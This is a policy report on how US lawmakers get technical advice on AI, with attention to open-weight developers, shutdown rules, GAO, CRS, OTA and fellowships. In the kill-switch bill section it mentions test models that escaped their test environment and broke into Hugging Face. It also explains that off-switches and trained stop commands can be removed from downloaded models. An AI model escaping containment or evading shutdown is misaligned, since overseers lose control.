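# How US Legislators Get Technical Advice on AI, and Whether Open-Source Developers Are Represented in It

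## What legislators need to know about AI, and who speaks for open source

Few members of the US Congress and state legislatures are technologists, and few of the staff who draft their laws on artificial intelligence are either. They get technical advice from research agencies inside the legislature, specialists paid by outside groups, hearing witnesses, expert panels, lobbyists and advocates. Critics say this advice comes disproportionately from policy generalists and companies that sell access to models they keep private, and that it leaves out people who build AI models and give them away.

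*How open-source software shapes AI policy*, which Brookings published in August 2021, before ChatGPT's release, argued that open-source software affects nearly every issue in AI policy but hardly figures in the discussion. Jeremy Howard, a researcher who helped develop the training recipe behind modern language models, wrote in *What policy makers need to know about AI* that few if any of the policymakers working on AI safety bills had a background in AI. As a result, Howard (2024) argued, they struggled to see what the bills' wording would do in practice.

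An AI law can fail for technical reasons. A legal duty that one developer can meet in minutes may be impossible for another, and a drafter who doesn't know this can accidentally outlaw a practice.

### How an AI bill gets written

A bill starts with an aim set by a member of Congress or a committee chair, for instance that AI companies should be able to switch off a dangerous system. Staff turn the aim into a policy by deciding who the rule covers, what they must do, and which agency will check that they comply.

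Different staff do this depending on where the bill begins. Personal staff work for one member and cover whatever that member votes on, so the person handling AI may also handle farm policy. Committee staff work for the chair or the minority party's senior member and cover only the committee's subjects. Leadership staff work for the party leaders, who decide what reaches the floor and negotiate large legislative packages.

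In June 2023 Axios listed eleven Democratic staffers working on AI, including all three kinds. Stuart Styron was senior tech policy counsel to Rep. Anna Eshoo, Michelle Benecke was senior counsel to the Senate's homeland security committee, and Michael Kuiken advised Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, on national security. Courtney Gibbons is the only one of the eleven whose scientific training Axios mentions. She was a mathematician on a fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and was helping the homeland security committee research and draft legislation. The profiles are very short, so others may have had technical degrees that Axios left out.

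House staff can get help with a bill's legal text from the nonpartisan lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel. Members don't have to use the office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution*, but its attorneys know both drafting and particular policy areas. In *Welcome to the Office of the Legislative Counsel*, the office describes its goal as understanding members' policy preferences and putting them into clear, legally effective language. Members still decide the policy. A lawyer there could write a legally sound requirement to shut down every copy of an AI model without being required to ask whether a developer could do it.

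The office doesn't serve the public, so companies, trade groups, advocates and professors take their comments to the member's staff, who choose whom to show a draft. Some also bring their own proposed text. After introduction, the bill goes to a committee, where hearings and amendments give everyone another chance to seek changes, this time mostly in public.

A recent bill shows part of this sequence. Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23. They cited an incident in which OpenAI's test models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for download. But Virtualization Review pointed out in *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) that the posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed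 the intrusion. The sponsors already had their aim and later used the incident to argue for it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), published the same day, included praise from two AI-safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, but quoted no open-source developer. That may mean nobody had consulted one, or only that the reporter lacked space.

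### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. A short program then combines them with a user's input to compute an answer. According to Howard, that program is under 300 lines of code for Meta's Llama 3. The answers to the legal questions about openness depend on who gets the file.

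The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines that it owns or rents, and users reach the model through a product such as ChatGPT or through a paid programming interface. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and modify it.

Under the strict definition of open-source AI, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, which weights alone don't allow. That definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Version 1.0 also requires sufficiently detailed information about the training data, as InfoQ reported in *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI* (2024).

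Several of the best-known "open" models fail this test. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for people who manage open source inside organisations, list Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite as non-compliant, and give Pythia, GPT-J and OLMo as examples of open-source AI. In political debate most people ignore the distinction and call any open-weight model open source, and Howard does the same for simplicity.

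### A shutdown rule, step by step

Suppose a bill says that a developer must be able to shut down every copy of its model.

A closed developer can comply with a shutdown requirement because it runs the model on its own machines. Users send questions to those machines and receive only the answers. To shut the model down, the company stops the program and cancels its customers' access. It knows where every copy is, unless someone has stolen the model file.

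On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

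For an open-weight developer the same order runs into trouble:

1. The developer posts the weights and code on a site such as Hugging Face.
2. People download them. Llama 3 had over eight million downloads in a single month of 2024, by the count in Tech Policy Press' *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*.
3. Each downloader runs the model on a machine of their own choosing. The model needs no connection to the developer, who may have no idea who these people are.
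4. Some of them modify the model and post the result. The AI Alliance, a coalition whose members include Meta and IBM, counted more than 600 such derivatives of Llama 3 in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*.
5. The shutdown order arrives. The developer can take down its own page and stop its own servers. Everyone else's copy keeps working.

Hiding a remote off-switch in the code wouldn't help much, because whoever holds the code can delete the lines that check for the signal. Training the model to obey a stop command fails too, since the holder can retrain it with little computation. Howard's example is Dolphin, a modified version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 that took about 0.03% of the original's training time. The retraining changed the model's description of Taiwan from an inseparable part of China to a sovereign state whose political status is complex.

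A drafter has to understand Howard's distinction between release and deployment to notice any of this. Releasing a model means giving its weights and code to someone else, while deploying it means running a system that uses them. Only a deployed system can be shut down. A closed developer controls every machine its model runs on, so a drafter who thinks only of closed products can write "developer" when they mean "operator" without seeing the mistake.

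A drafter who sees the problem has several options. One is to limit the duty to copies the developer holds. SB 1047's author says he clarified the California bill this way after open-source complaints, according to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024). The drafter can also place the duty on whoever runs the model, or leave the sentence alone, knowing that it forbids open release of every model it covers.

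Some people would choose the ban deliberately, and for a serious reason. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can bypass its safeguards by retraining it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses these risks, but also credits open weights with enabling research and widening access. Howard argues that a list of numbers harms nobody until someone deploys it, so the law should govern deployment rather than release. But a criminal running a downloaded model in private is also a deployer, and won't comply with a requirement to maintain an off-switch. Release may be the last point at which the law applies to someone inclined to obey it. Technical knowledge doesn't settle this dispute, but it lets legislators make an informed choice.

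Whoever drafted the House bill seems to have considered this problem. Its shutdown duty applies only to a company that operates the model or a system containing it, offers it to others through an interface or hosted service, and, together with its affiliates, takes in at least $500 million a year from it, so a lab that only posts weights would not have this duty. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year and would have to consider how developers make weights available. In an August interview urging the bill's passage, Lieu spoke specifically of "advanced closed-weight models" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

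On a strict reading, the bill would still impose an impossible duty on a large company that sells hosted access to a model and also posts the model's weights. The company would have to be able to "shut down such technology", and the bill doesn't limit that requirement to the copies the company runs.

### Three groups with different stakes

"Open source" in these debates covers at least three sets of people.

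Community and nonprofit developers build models for research or public benefit. EleutherAI, which began as an online volunteer collective, made Pythia and GPT-J. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, makes OLMo. Mozilla, best known for the Firefox browser, supports open AI projects and argues for them in Washington.

Some companies profit from open weights. Meta gave away the Llama models. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and publishes models itself, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that build on open models.

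The users include academic researchers and many startups, which often can't afford to train a model from scratch (Understanding AI, *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*). Larger businesses care too. In December 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

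All of them would object to the shutdown rule, but they disagree on other questions, such as an exemption for "open-source AI". If the bill uses the Open Source Initiative's definition, the exemption covers OLMo but not Llama. That suits a nonprofit that already publishes its data, and perhaps a researcher who wants more companies to do so, but it doesn't help Meta or a startup built on Llama.

An exemption for small developers divides open-source developers differently, because it covers EleutherAI but not Meta. Even exempt startups could be affected indirectly. The AI Alliance warned that compliance costs could stop large companies from releasing the models that small ones depend on.

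Liability may be the sharpest conflict. The AI Alliance wants regulators to focus on how people use models instead of how developers build them. In *The Open Source Community and U.S. Public Policy*, the Open Source Initiative's US policy manager asks legislators not to punish someone who shared code and had no part in deploying it. Both requests would protect the person who releases the model. But someone has to bear the liability, and it would often be the startup that put the model into a product.

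Their interests also differ over China. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (Manhattan Institute, 2026) argues that Chinese labs have become the global default for open-weight AI. A bill that Congress advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026). An American company that releases models has more reason to like the bill than a university lab that relies on Qwen, a Chinese model.

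Running and adapting an open model takes hardware, further training and oversight that only a few organisations can supply. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that public institutions should provide them. A nonprofit with no data centre needs this public support far more than Meta does. Because their needs differ, it matters who speaks for open source when legislators take advice.

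### The criticism as premises

Laid out as an argument, the criticism has three parts:

1. The people who draft AI bills depend on outsiders for technical advice.
2. Most of those outsiders are neither open-source developers nor working engineers.
3. As a result, bills assume that one company controls its product from training through to use.

Signs that legislators depend on outsiders would include staff without technical training, little in-house research and bill text that matches a lobbyist's draft. Evidence against it would be staff or legislative research agencies catching errors like the shutdown rule by themselves. So far the signs favour the critics. The Axios list supports them, and the Open Source Initiative says legislative staff cover many issues and have time for only a general sense of each. But the Initiative's job is to educate staff, so it has some reason to emphasise what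 they don't know.

One can count who gives the advice using witness lists, panel rosters, fellows' résumés, lobbying reports and public comments. The premise makes two claims, that few advisers build models and that few speak for open source. These need separate counts, because an OpenAI engineer who builds models may have no stake in open weights, and a Mozilla lobbyist who speaks for open source may never have trained a model. If either group is well represented, that half of the premise is wrong. Community developers do appear in some records. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, studied open models in 2024, EleutherAI filed comments alongside OpenAI, Google and Meta, as the law firm Fenwick noted in *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*.

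The hardest step to establish is that advice affected a bill's text. The best evidence would be a duty that only a company hosting the model can perform, which drafters wrote before any open-source developer had reached the staff and removed soon after one did. Evidence against the premise would include a first public draft that already limits duties to copies of the model under the developer's control, or proof that the drafters understood the effect on open models and wanted it.

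A bill can also get a technical distinction wrong by mistake, even when someone involved understood it. Howard criticised SB 1047 for regulating models rather than systems, then added a note to the article with an explanation from a California legislative committee. According to the note, the original definition was meant for systems, and an error in the definition had caused the problem.

### Presence and effect

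Presence means that someone from an interest attends when legislators take advice, or at least submits a written comment. Effect means that the interest's concerns appear in the text of a bill, report or rule. Either one is only weak evidence of the other.

EleutherAI's comment is evidence that open-source developers took part in the debate. The federal report that followed in July 2024 recommended collecting more evidence before regulating open models, a result those developers could accept. EleutherAI may not have caused it, since far larger companies also filed comments. Policy can also favor open-source developers without their taking part. The September bill to promote American open models offers nonprofit developers something they might have asked for, but its stated purpose is to compete with China.

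To trace how advice affected a bill, a researcher can compare its dated versions, find the words that changed, and check who had asked for each change and when. A sponsor's own account helps, though sponsors like to appear responsive. The method works only on public versions, and House legislative counsel keep their work with members confidential, including whether anyone requested a draft. If an open-source developer talked a staffer out of a bad shutdown clause by phone a month before the bill was introduced, the public texts would not distinguish that developer from one nobody had consulted.

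## Congress's own experts: staff, the research service, the audit office and the abolished technology office

If Congress employed enough technical specialists, one of them could remove a shutdown clause that is impossible to comply with before any open-source developer had heard of the bill. Congress does have some specialists on committee staffs, at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), and at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending. Until 1995 it also had an office that studied only technology.

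In-house experts haven't always kept bad drafts from being released. In 2016 legislators drafted a bipartisan bill that would have effectively banned end-to-end encryption, which stops anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message. Like a careless shutdown rule, the bill would have outlawed a whole way of building software. Privacy experts widely criticised it, according to *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023), by Maya Kornberg and Martha Kinsella of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University.

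### Fewer staff than in 1994

Congressional committees have 33% fewer staff than in 1994, and the support agencies have 39% fewer, according to the R Street Institute's *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress*, an undated commentary. Older but more detailed figures from the Brennan Center show that GAO lost nearly 35% of its staff and CRS more than 27% between 1994 and 2015, while the House science committee lost nearly 45% between 1994 and 2016.

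In a 2016 survey that Kornberg and Kinsella cite, 81% of senior congressional staff called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had. The survey covered policy in general and came before GAO built its current science team, so it's weak evidence about AI today. More recently, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer for *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that staffers arrive saying their boss wants to do something on AI and has given them no other direction. His organisation trains congressional staff, so he probably meets the ones who need help.

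Only 2% of congressional staff have PhDs, according to the Brennan Center. This is a crude measure of technical expertise, since many good engineers don't have a PhD, and specialists are spread unevenly across offices. Eddie Bernice Johnson, then chair of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, said at a December 2019 hearing that many of the committee's staff had PhDs and that they also helped other members' offices, according to the transcript, *Experts Needed* (2020). Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-wrote a draft framework for governing the most advanced models, has a master's degree in AI. He has complained about how much time he spends telling colleagues that the chief danger isn't evil robots with lasers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress*.

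Without its own experts, Congress may have to rely on what vendors tell it. Between 2005 and 2011, it spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of border sensors and cameras. Boeing built the fence, which never worked properly. Signs of trouble had appeared by 2007, the year Congress heard testimony that the fence would use proven technology. The Brennan Center concludes that Congress relied on Boeing's account.

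### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get advice independent of vendors. OTA's studies included one on air pollution, produced during the long debates over the Clean Air Act in the 1980s and 1990s.

A study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) began when a committee chair requested it. A board of twelve legislators, balanced between the parties, had to approve it. OTA's staff researched and wrote the report, with advice from a panel of people from industry, universities and elsewhere. After outsiders reviewed the draft, OTA sent the finished report to the committee and a summary to every member of Congress. OTA normally set out policy options and left the choice to legislators.

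Besides writing the air pollution report, the staff supplied modelling to the House and Senate committees working on the law, so that members could see what different provisions would do. Committees working on an AI bill need the same kind of help. A general report on open models may be out of date by the time they start to amend the bill, and a sentence added the night before may contain a mistake that the report doesn't cover.

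OTA produced about 700 reports by Johnson's count and 750 by Transformer's, or roughly 30 a year. Its budget was $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's dollars.

Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, after Republicans led by Newt Gingrich won the House on a promise of smaller government. Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican who was in Congress at the time, explained at the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology hearing that many in his party thought OTA duplicated other resources, and many believed it had stopped being neutral.

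The duplication argument looks weak in hindsight, because GAO began doing technology assessments only in 2002, seven years after OTA closed. Neutrality is harder to judge, but not all Republicans shared the complaint. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had served on OTA's board, called OTA "one of the few truly neutral sources of information for the Congress". Rep. Sherry Boehlert, another Republican, defended it in the House.

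An OTA panel on AI could have included Meta, a university lab and a volunteer collective such as EleutherAI alongside a closed developer, and each would have had to answer the others. But OTA's design did not guarantee any of them a place. Their inclusion would have depended on whether the staff knew that these groups existed and wanted different things.

### The Congressional Research Service

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, had 609 employees and a budget of about $107 million in 2015, according to the Brennan Center. In June 2025, a House subcommittee advanced a spending bill that would have cut the whole Library's budget by roughly 10%, to $767.6 million, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025).

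A staffer drafting a shutdown rule might ask CRS what an open-weight model is. The answer would take between an hour and three weeks and run to one to five pages, judging by the National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019), a review that Congress ordered. No board has to approve the request, and the CRS analyst summarises what others have written without convening an outside panel.

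Congressional staff value CRS's research. The Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress*, a Harvard study that drew on more than 140 people, found that CRS analysts had a reputation for compiling research quickly and knowing the history of earlier bills. In the Brennan Center's report, former Rep. E. Thomas Coleman praised CRS's background information but said that members often needed other experts to brief them fully.

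A CRS analyst can more easily find a developer who publishes policy papers than one who publishes only code and model weights, even if the code would answer a staffer's question.

CRS also used to lend specialists to committees, where they could work alongside the people writing a bill. It no longer does, though the House Appropriations Committee has looked at bringing the practice back. Reviving it might help open-source developers more than another background report would, because an analyst who sees the draft can ask whether "developer" should be "operator".

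CRS publishes general reports, including 90 on science and technology in 2018, but it answers individual congressional offices confidentially. If one of its analysts warned a drafter that a clause would ban open releases, the public record wouldn't show it. So a shortage of CRS reports on open-weight models wouldn't prove that CRS had ignored the subject.

### GAO's science and technology team

In January 2019 GAO set up a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, partly to do what OTA had done. It grew from 49 people that year to 166 at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). GAO planned to reach 175 a year later if Congress provided the money.

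Congress instead kept GAO's appropriation flat at $811.9 million a year from fiscal 2024 through 2026. Flat funding supports fewer people when pay and health care costs rise. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Acting Comptroller General Orice Williams Brown (2026) asked for 5.9% more and said that even this would support only 3,210 full-time posts across GAO, 10.2% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. The team may therefore never have reached 175, and 166 is the safer number.

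The House bill of June 2025 would have taken most of its savings from GAO and the Library of Congress. MeriTalk reported that Gene Dodaro, who then led GAO, warned the bill would force the agency to cut at least 2,200 people, or 63% of its workforce, and undo the growth in its scientific expertise. The final budget for fiscal 2026 didn't include that cut.

GAO's budget tables don't show what the science team costs, but a rough estimate for its 166 people is $34 million a year. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* shows that the agency spent about $205,000 on personnel per full-time post in fiscal 2024. Specialists may cost more than the average, and the estimate leaves out computers and office space.

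The team's members hold more than 100 advanced degrees, including 42 PhDs, in fields such as microbiology, materials chemistry and aerospace engineering. Fewer work directly with AI. GAO's Innovation Lab, which is part of the team, has 15 staff, including eight data scientists and three technologists. The lab is testing a generative AI system on GAO's own machines. GAO doesn't name the model, but if it is open-weight, some of Congress's advisers have first-hand experience of open models.

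In 2023 and 2024 GAO experts also advised eight committees and five members' offices on 17 draft bills. GAO describes these as AI legislation, although one of the topics was infectious disease. In one case the experts advised committee staff continuously for six months before the committee voted on several AI bills, sometimes replying within 24 hours. Someone drafting a shutdown clause would need roughly this kind of help. GAO doesn't identify the bills, so outsiders can't check whether its experts raised a problem with open weights.

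There's some evidence that the team's advice reaches legislators in time to affect a bill. During the debate on the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American chip factories, the team compiled more than 70 policy options and briefed committees before publishing its report, according to Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023). The article doesn't compare those options with the final text, so it doesn't show whether the advice changed the law.

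GAO, assessing its own work, wrote in 2025 that it had "substantially closed" the gaps that the National Academy of Public Administration had found in four of the six kinds of science support Congress needed. In The Hill, the team cited more than 140 hires and work with 23 committees. Kevin Kosar, a former CRS employee now at the American Enterprise Institute, called the team "better than nothing" in Transformer, but not a full replacement for OTA. He has argued for rebuilding OTA since at least 2018.

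### Whom GAO asked about generative AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2024, shows more clearly who gets heard. Senators Gary Peters and Edward Markey had asked GAO to describe how companies develop generative AI, which produces text and images. Over about four months, GAO staff read company documents and research papers, interviewed developers, and sent a draft to outside experts for technical comments.

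GAO interviewed eight of the leading AI companies that had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. At least three of them (Meta, Nvidia and Stability AI) had released model weights, so companies that benefit from openness did take part. EleutherAI and Ai2 weren't among the eight, though either could have been among the reviewers, whom GAO doesn't name.

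GAO's text doesn't distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. It lists monitoring after release as a common practice and mentions a developer that restricts users who break its rules, but it doesn't mention that developers can't do either once someone has downloaded the weights. A staffer who turned this list into legal duties could easily repeat the mistake in the shutdown rule, even though GAO interviewed Meta.

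GAO's choice of companies also limited its findings. The companies wouldn't disclose details of how they screened their training data, so GAO couldn't judge how well they did it. EleutherAI and Ai2 publish those details, and interviewing either one would have given GAO at least one process it could examine from start to finish.

GAO's selection was defensible. The senators asked about commercial developers, which largely ruled out nonprofits before GAO chose anybody, and using the White House list was a way to avoid picking favourites. But the White House had chosen whom to invite in 2023, and GAO carried that choice into its own study, without anyone necessarily being hostile to open source.

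GAO has rules about balance between sectors. Outside experts review every technology assessment, and GAO says they represent industry, academia, government and nongovernmental organisations. It also consults the Polaris Council, 23 senior figures from universities, industry and civil society who meet three times a year. A review group with one person each from OpenAI, a university law school and a think tank would satisfy the balance rules without including an open-source developer.

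Committees also ask GAO to recommend witnesses, so its contacts can affect whom Congress hears from directly. In 2024, House committee staff asked two of GAO's senior scientists to recommend non-federal witnesses for an AI roundtable. If GAO mostly knows large companies and professors, it will probably recommend mostly them.

Brown's testimony lists 44 technology assessments, finished or under way, since 2019. Eight have artificial intelligence in the title, on subjects from drug development to cybersecurity, and none of the titles mentions open models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body outside GAO and CRS, addresses open models directly in *Two Loops* (2026). The paper separates fully open-source models from open-weight ones, as a drafter would need to, but its subject is how China's open models strengthen Chinese industry rather than how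 an American rule would affect a volunteer developer.

### Rebuilding, and who would get in

The most ambitious proposal is a new technology office. Zach Graves, who wrote a 2018 paper with Kosar on rebuilding OTA, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost close to $100 million a year. That is more than twice OTA's old budget, adjusted for inflation, and about an eighth of what Congress gives GAO. Graves also thinks the office would have to work differently because committees have less power than they did in the 1990s. The Belfer Center wants a body with leaders from both parties and both chambers. It would offer options rather than a single answer and consult outsiders during its work.

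Opponents can say that Congress already has GAO, CRS and plenty of outside advice, and that legislators are supposed to be generalists. Lucas warned against looking at OTA "with rose-colored glasses". The political objection may matter more than these arguments. Kosar points out that voters tend to think Congress is already overstaffed, so few members want to argue for a bigger budget.

The National Academy of Public Administration considered a new agency but recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and adding an office for a congressional science adviser. This smaller change avoids some duplication and leaves most of the work with the existing agencies and their existing contacts.

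A cheaper idea is to add a hub to GAO's science team. The Federation of American Scientists proposes about 100 staff who would build long-term relationships between legislators and outside experts, set up advisory councils, and screen the experts for conflicts of interest. The Brennan Center proposes a similar hub, with screening modelled on the rules for executive-branch advisory committees. A staff of 100 would cost roughly $22 million a year, based on GAO's average personnel cost of about $221,000 a post for fiscal 2026.

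The hub could help open-source developers, because its job would include finding experts whom Congress doesn't already know. The Federation also wants it to learn from the UK Parliament, which has tried to hear from more women and people of colour. The hub could make the same effort to hear from people who build and release models.

Conflict screening may work against this. Many of the people who understand AI best work for companies with a large stake in the rules. A strict screen would exclude engineers at OpenAI, but also those at Meta and the founder of a startup built on Llama. Academics and policy analysts would pass most easily, so the hub could remove company influence but add more generalists. A nonprofit developer might pass the financial test while still having a strong interest in keeping open releases legal. The hub would do better to have experts disclose their interests and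 then choose people whose interests differ.

If the hub were in GAO, its search for neglected experts would also have to compete for money with audits required by law. At least 95% of GAO's resources go to work that Congress has requested or required, and the agency is shrinking.

More committee staff would put expertise closest to the text of bills. The Belfer Center found that committee staff evaluate technical information, connect members to experts and make decisions about legislation. Congress has lost more than 1,000 committee positions over three decades. Restoring them would cost more than $220 million a year if each cost as much as a position at GAO. Hiring one engineer for each committee that handles AI bills would cost a tiny fraction of that. Party leaders may resist either change, since stronger committees can weaken leaders' authority.

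Extra money wouldn't necessarily bring in people who build models. Many congressional careers start with an unpaid internship, and the Belfer Center notes that someone with a PhD won't want to start that way. If committees use bigger budgets to hire the same way, they'll get more generalists. The Center recommends recruiting experienced scientists and engineers directly, and sponsored fellowships are already one way in. A committee could also include experience training or releasing a model in the job description, though the chair would still decide what the bill says.

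None of these proposals guarantees that an open-source developer sees a bill while it can still change. The House Natural Resources Committee found an inexpensive way to do something close to that in 2019, when it posted a draft environmental justice bill on an online platform, PopVox, and invited comments. About half of the comments ended up in the bill's text, according to the Brennan Center. Chris Espinosa, the committee's outreach director at the time, said people could take part without having a lobbyist in Washington. A volunteer open-source developer could comment on an AI bill in the same way, although the committee would still need someone with the technical knowledge to understand the comment.

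## Fellows, briefings and courses paid for from outside

A congressional office can get a technical specialist by hosting a sponsored fellow, who works there for a fixed term while an outside organisation pays the salary. Courtney Gibbons, the mathematician on Axios's 2023 list of AI staffers, was on a fellowship. Nonprofits can pay people to work in Congress under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

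Fellowships could help with both of the critics' complaints, that too few advisers build models and that too few speak for open source. A fellow can be a working engineer, and may see a bill while it's still a private draft, early enough to correct a bad shutdown clause. Whether fellowships help depends largely on the nonprofits that choose the fellows.

### From application to Capitol Hill

TechCongress, which a former House aide founded in 2015, takes applications in the summer. Candidates write a policy memo and go through several rounds of interviews. Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* reports that the program looked in its early years for people with degrees or experience in science and engineering, but has since accepted journalists, economists and public health researchers. For 2026 it also sought specialists in climate, space, criminal justice and digital government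 services, so a TechCongress "technologist" may never have written software.

Bordelon's Politico investigation, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023), quotes the founder as calling it "a red flag" when applicants wanted to work only on AI. This wariness helps keep out single-issue advocates, but it could also count against someone who has spent five years building open models and wants to work on the rules for them.

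Sixteen fellows arrived in Washington in January 2026 for three weeks of training. They learned which committees handle which subjects and how to write memos and plan hearings, and they toured the Congressional Research Service. On January 29 they met staff from offices that might host them, then interviewed with offices in February and March. TechCongress says some offices at the January event work on export controls, national security, foreign affairs and the power grid.

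TechCongress' list of placements, *Where They're Serving*, includes 15 fellows. Nine have AI in their portfolios, and none has a portfolio that mentions open source or open weights. A fellow reports to a senior member of the host's staff, such as the legislative director, according to a TechCongress (2026) advertisement. If that person isn't interested in open models, the fellow may never get to work on them.

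The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places specialists in AI and biotechnology, similarly trains its fellows, helps match them with a host and pays them for one or two years. The salary for the 2026 cohort was $113,000, or $75,000 for junior fellows, according to the institute's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*.

Most fellows then leave Congress. TechCongress's founder told Bordelon that two-thirds of its fellows wanted to stay, but just under a third could. By the end of 2025, 35 of the more than 130 people TechCongress had placed had become full-time congressional staff. One of them, Connor Sandagata, now advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and export controls. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute objected that fellows usually rotate out within a year or two, so Congress accumulates little expertise.

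### A year in Senator Kelly's office

Kiri Wagstaff worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory from 2003 to 2022, applying machine learning to space exploration. In 2023 she joined an AI fellowship run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). She interviewed with a panel on August 15, received a job offer three days later and flew to Washington on August 30 (Wagstaff 2026, *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*).

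She spent the next year advising Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. She analysed AI bills, suggested new ones, trained the office's staff to use AI, and met companies, federal agencies and constituents. Although she was a specialist AI fellow, she also covered NASA, commercial space and aviation bills.

Wagstaff had written research papers but never legislation. She gave Kelly a list of ideas, he chose which to pursue, and one became a bill. She thought people were getting into trouble because they didn't understand AI, and her examples included lawyers who had trusted court cases that a chatbot had invented.

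The bill also needed a Republican partner, ideally one on the Senate Commerce Committee. Wagstaff (2025) writes in *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* that one office told her it was busy with a different AI topic and another asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota eventually agreed, and he and Kelly introduced the Consumers LEARN AI Act on July 30, 2024, eleven months after Wagstaff flew to Washington. The bill directed the Commerce Department to write a national strategy for teaching consumers about AI and to run a public campaign.

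The bill didn't pass. In May 2025 four senators introduced a new version that combined it with a similar bill by Todd Young and Brian Schatz. The new bill included a five-year campaign but no national strategy or funding. As of July 2025, the Commerce Committee had not acted on it.

This is good evidence that a fellow can affect legislation, because the idea was on Wagstaff's list before it was in a bill. We can learn less from it about open models, because a consumer education campaign doesn't restrict any developer. Wagstaff also doesn't name the bills she analysed for Kelly, which might have contained a mistake like the shutdown clause.

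Congressional offices want more fellows than they get. AAAS had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings, so more than half went unfilled.

### Who pays

LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gave TechCongress its first funding. By 2023 it had stopped taking corporate donations and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations, according to Bordelon.

AAAS has placed scientists in government for about 50 years, and most of the money for its main programme comes from the federal government, foundations and nonprofits. But Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied roughly 35% of the funding for Wagstaff's cohort of six. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, proposed the cohort to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July 2023. He then wrote to friends, many of whom ran the companies, to ask for money.

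Mundie argued that good policy requires talking to "the people who actually are doing the stuff". An open-source developer could say the same.

The five companies had different interests in open weights. IBM and Nvidia publish open models, while OpenAI mainly sells access to closed ones. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation also had a fellow "presented by" Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, was by then giving away its Llama models. Corporate sponsors of fellows therefore included companies that wouldn't gain from restricting open weights.

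Horizon's money came mostly from philanthropy. Its first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, gave another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that Open Philanthropy had also been an early backer of OpenAI.

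More recent donors are harder to identify. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists 2024 grants to Horizon of $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both organizations manage donor-advised funds, so the filings name the fund rather than the person who recommended the grant. Horizon says it accepts no corporate or government money, according to the directory fundsforNGOs, but that policy would still allow donations from people who became rich from OpenAI's shares.

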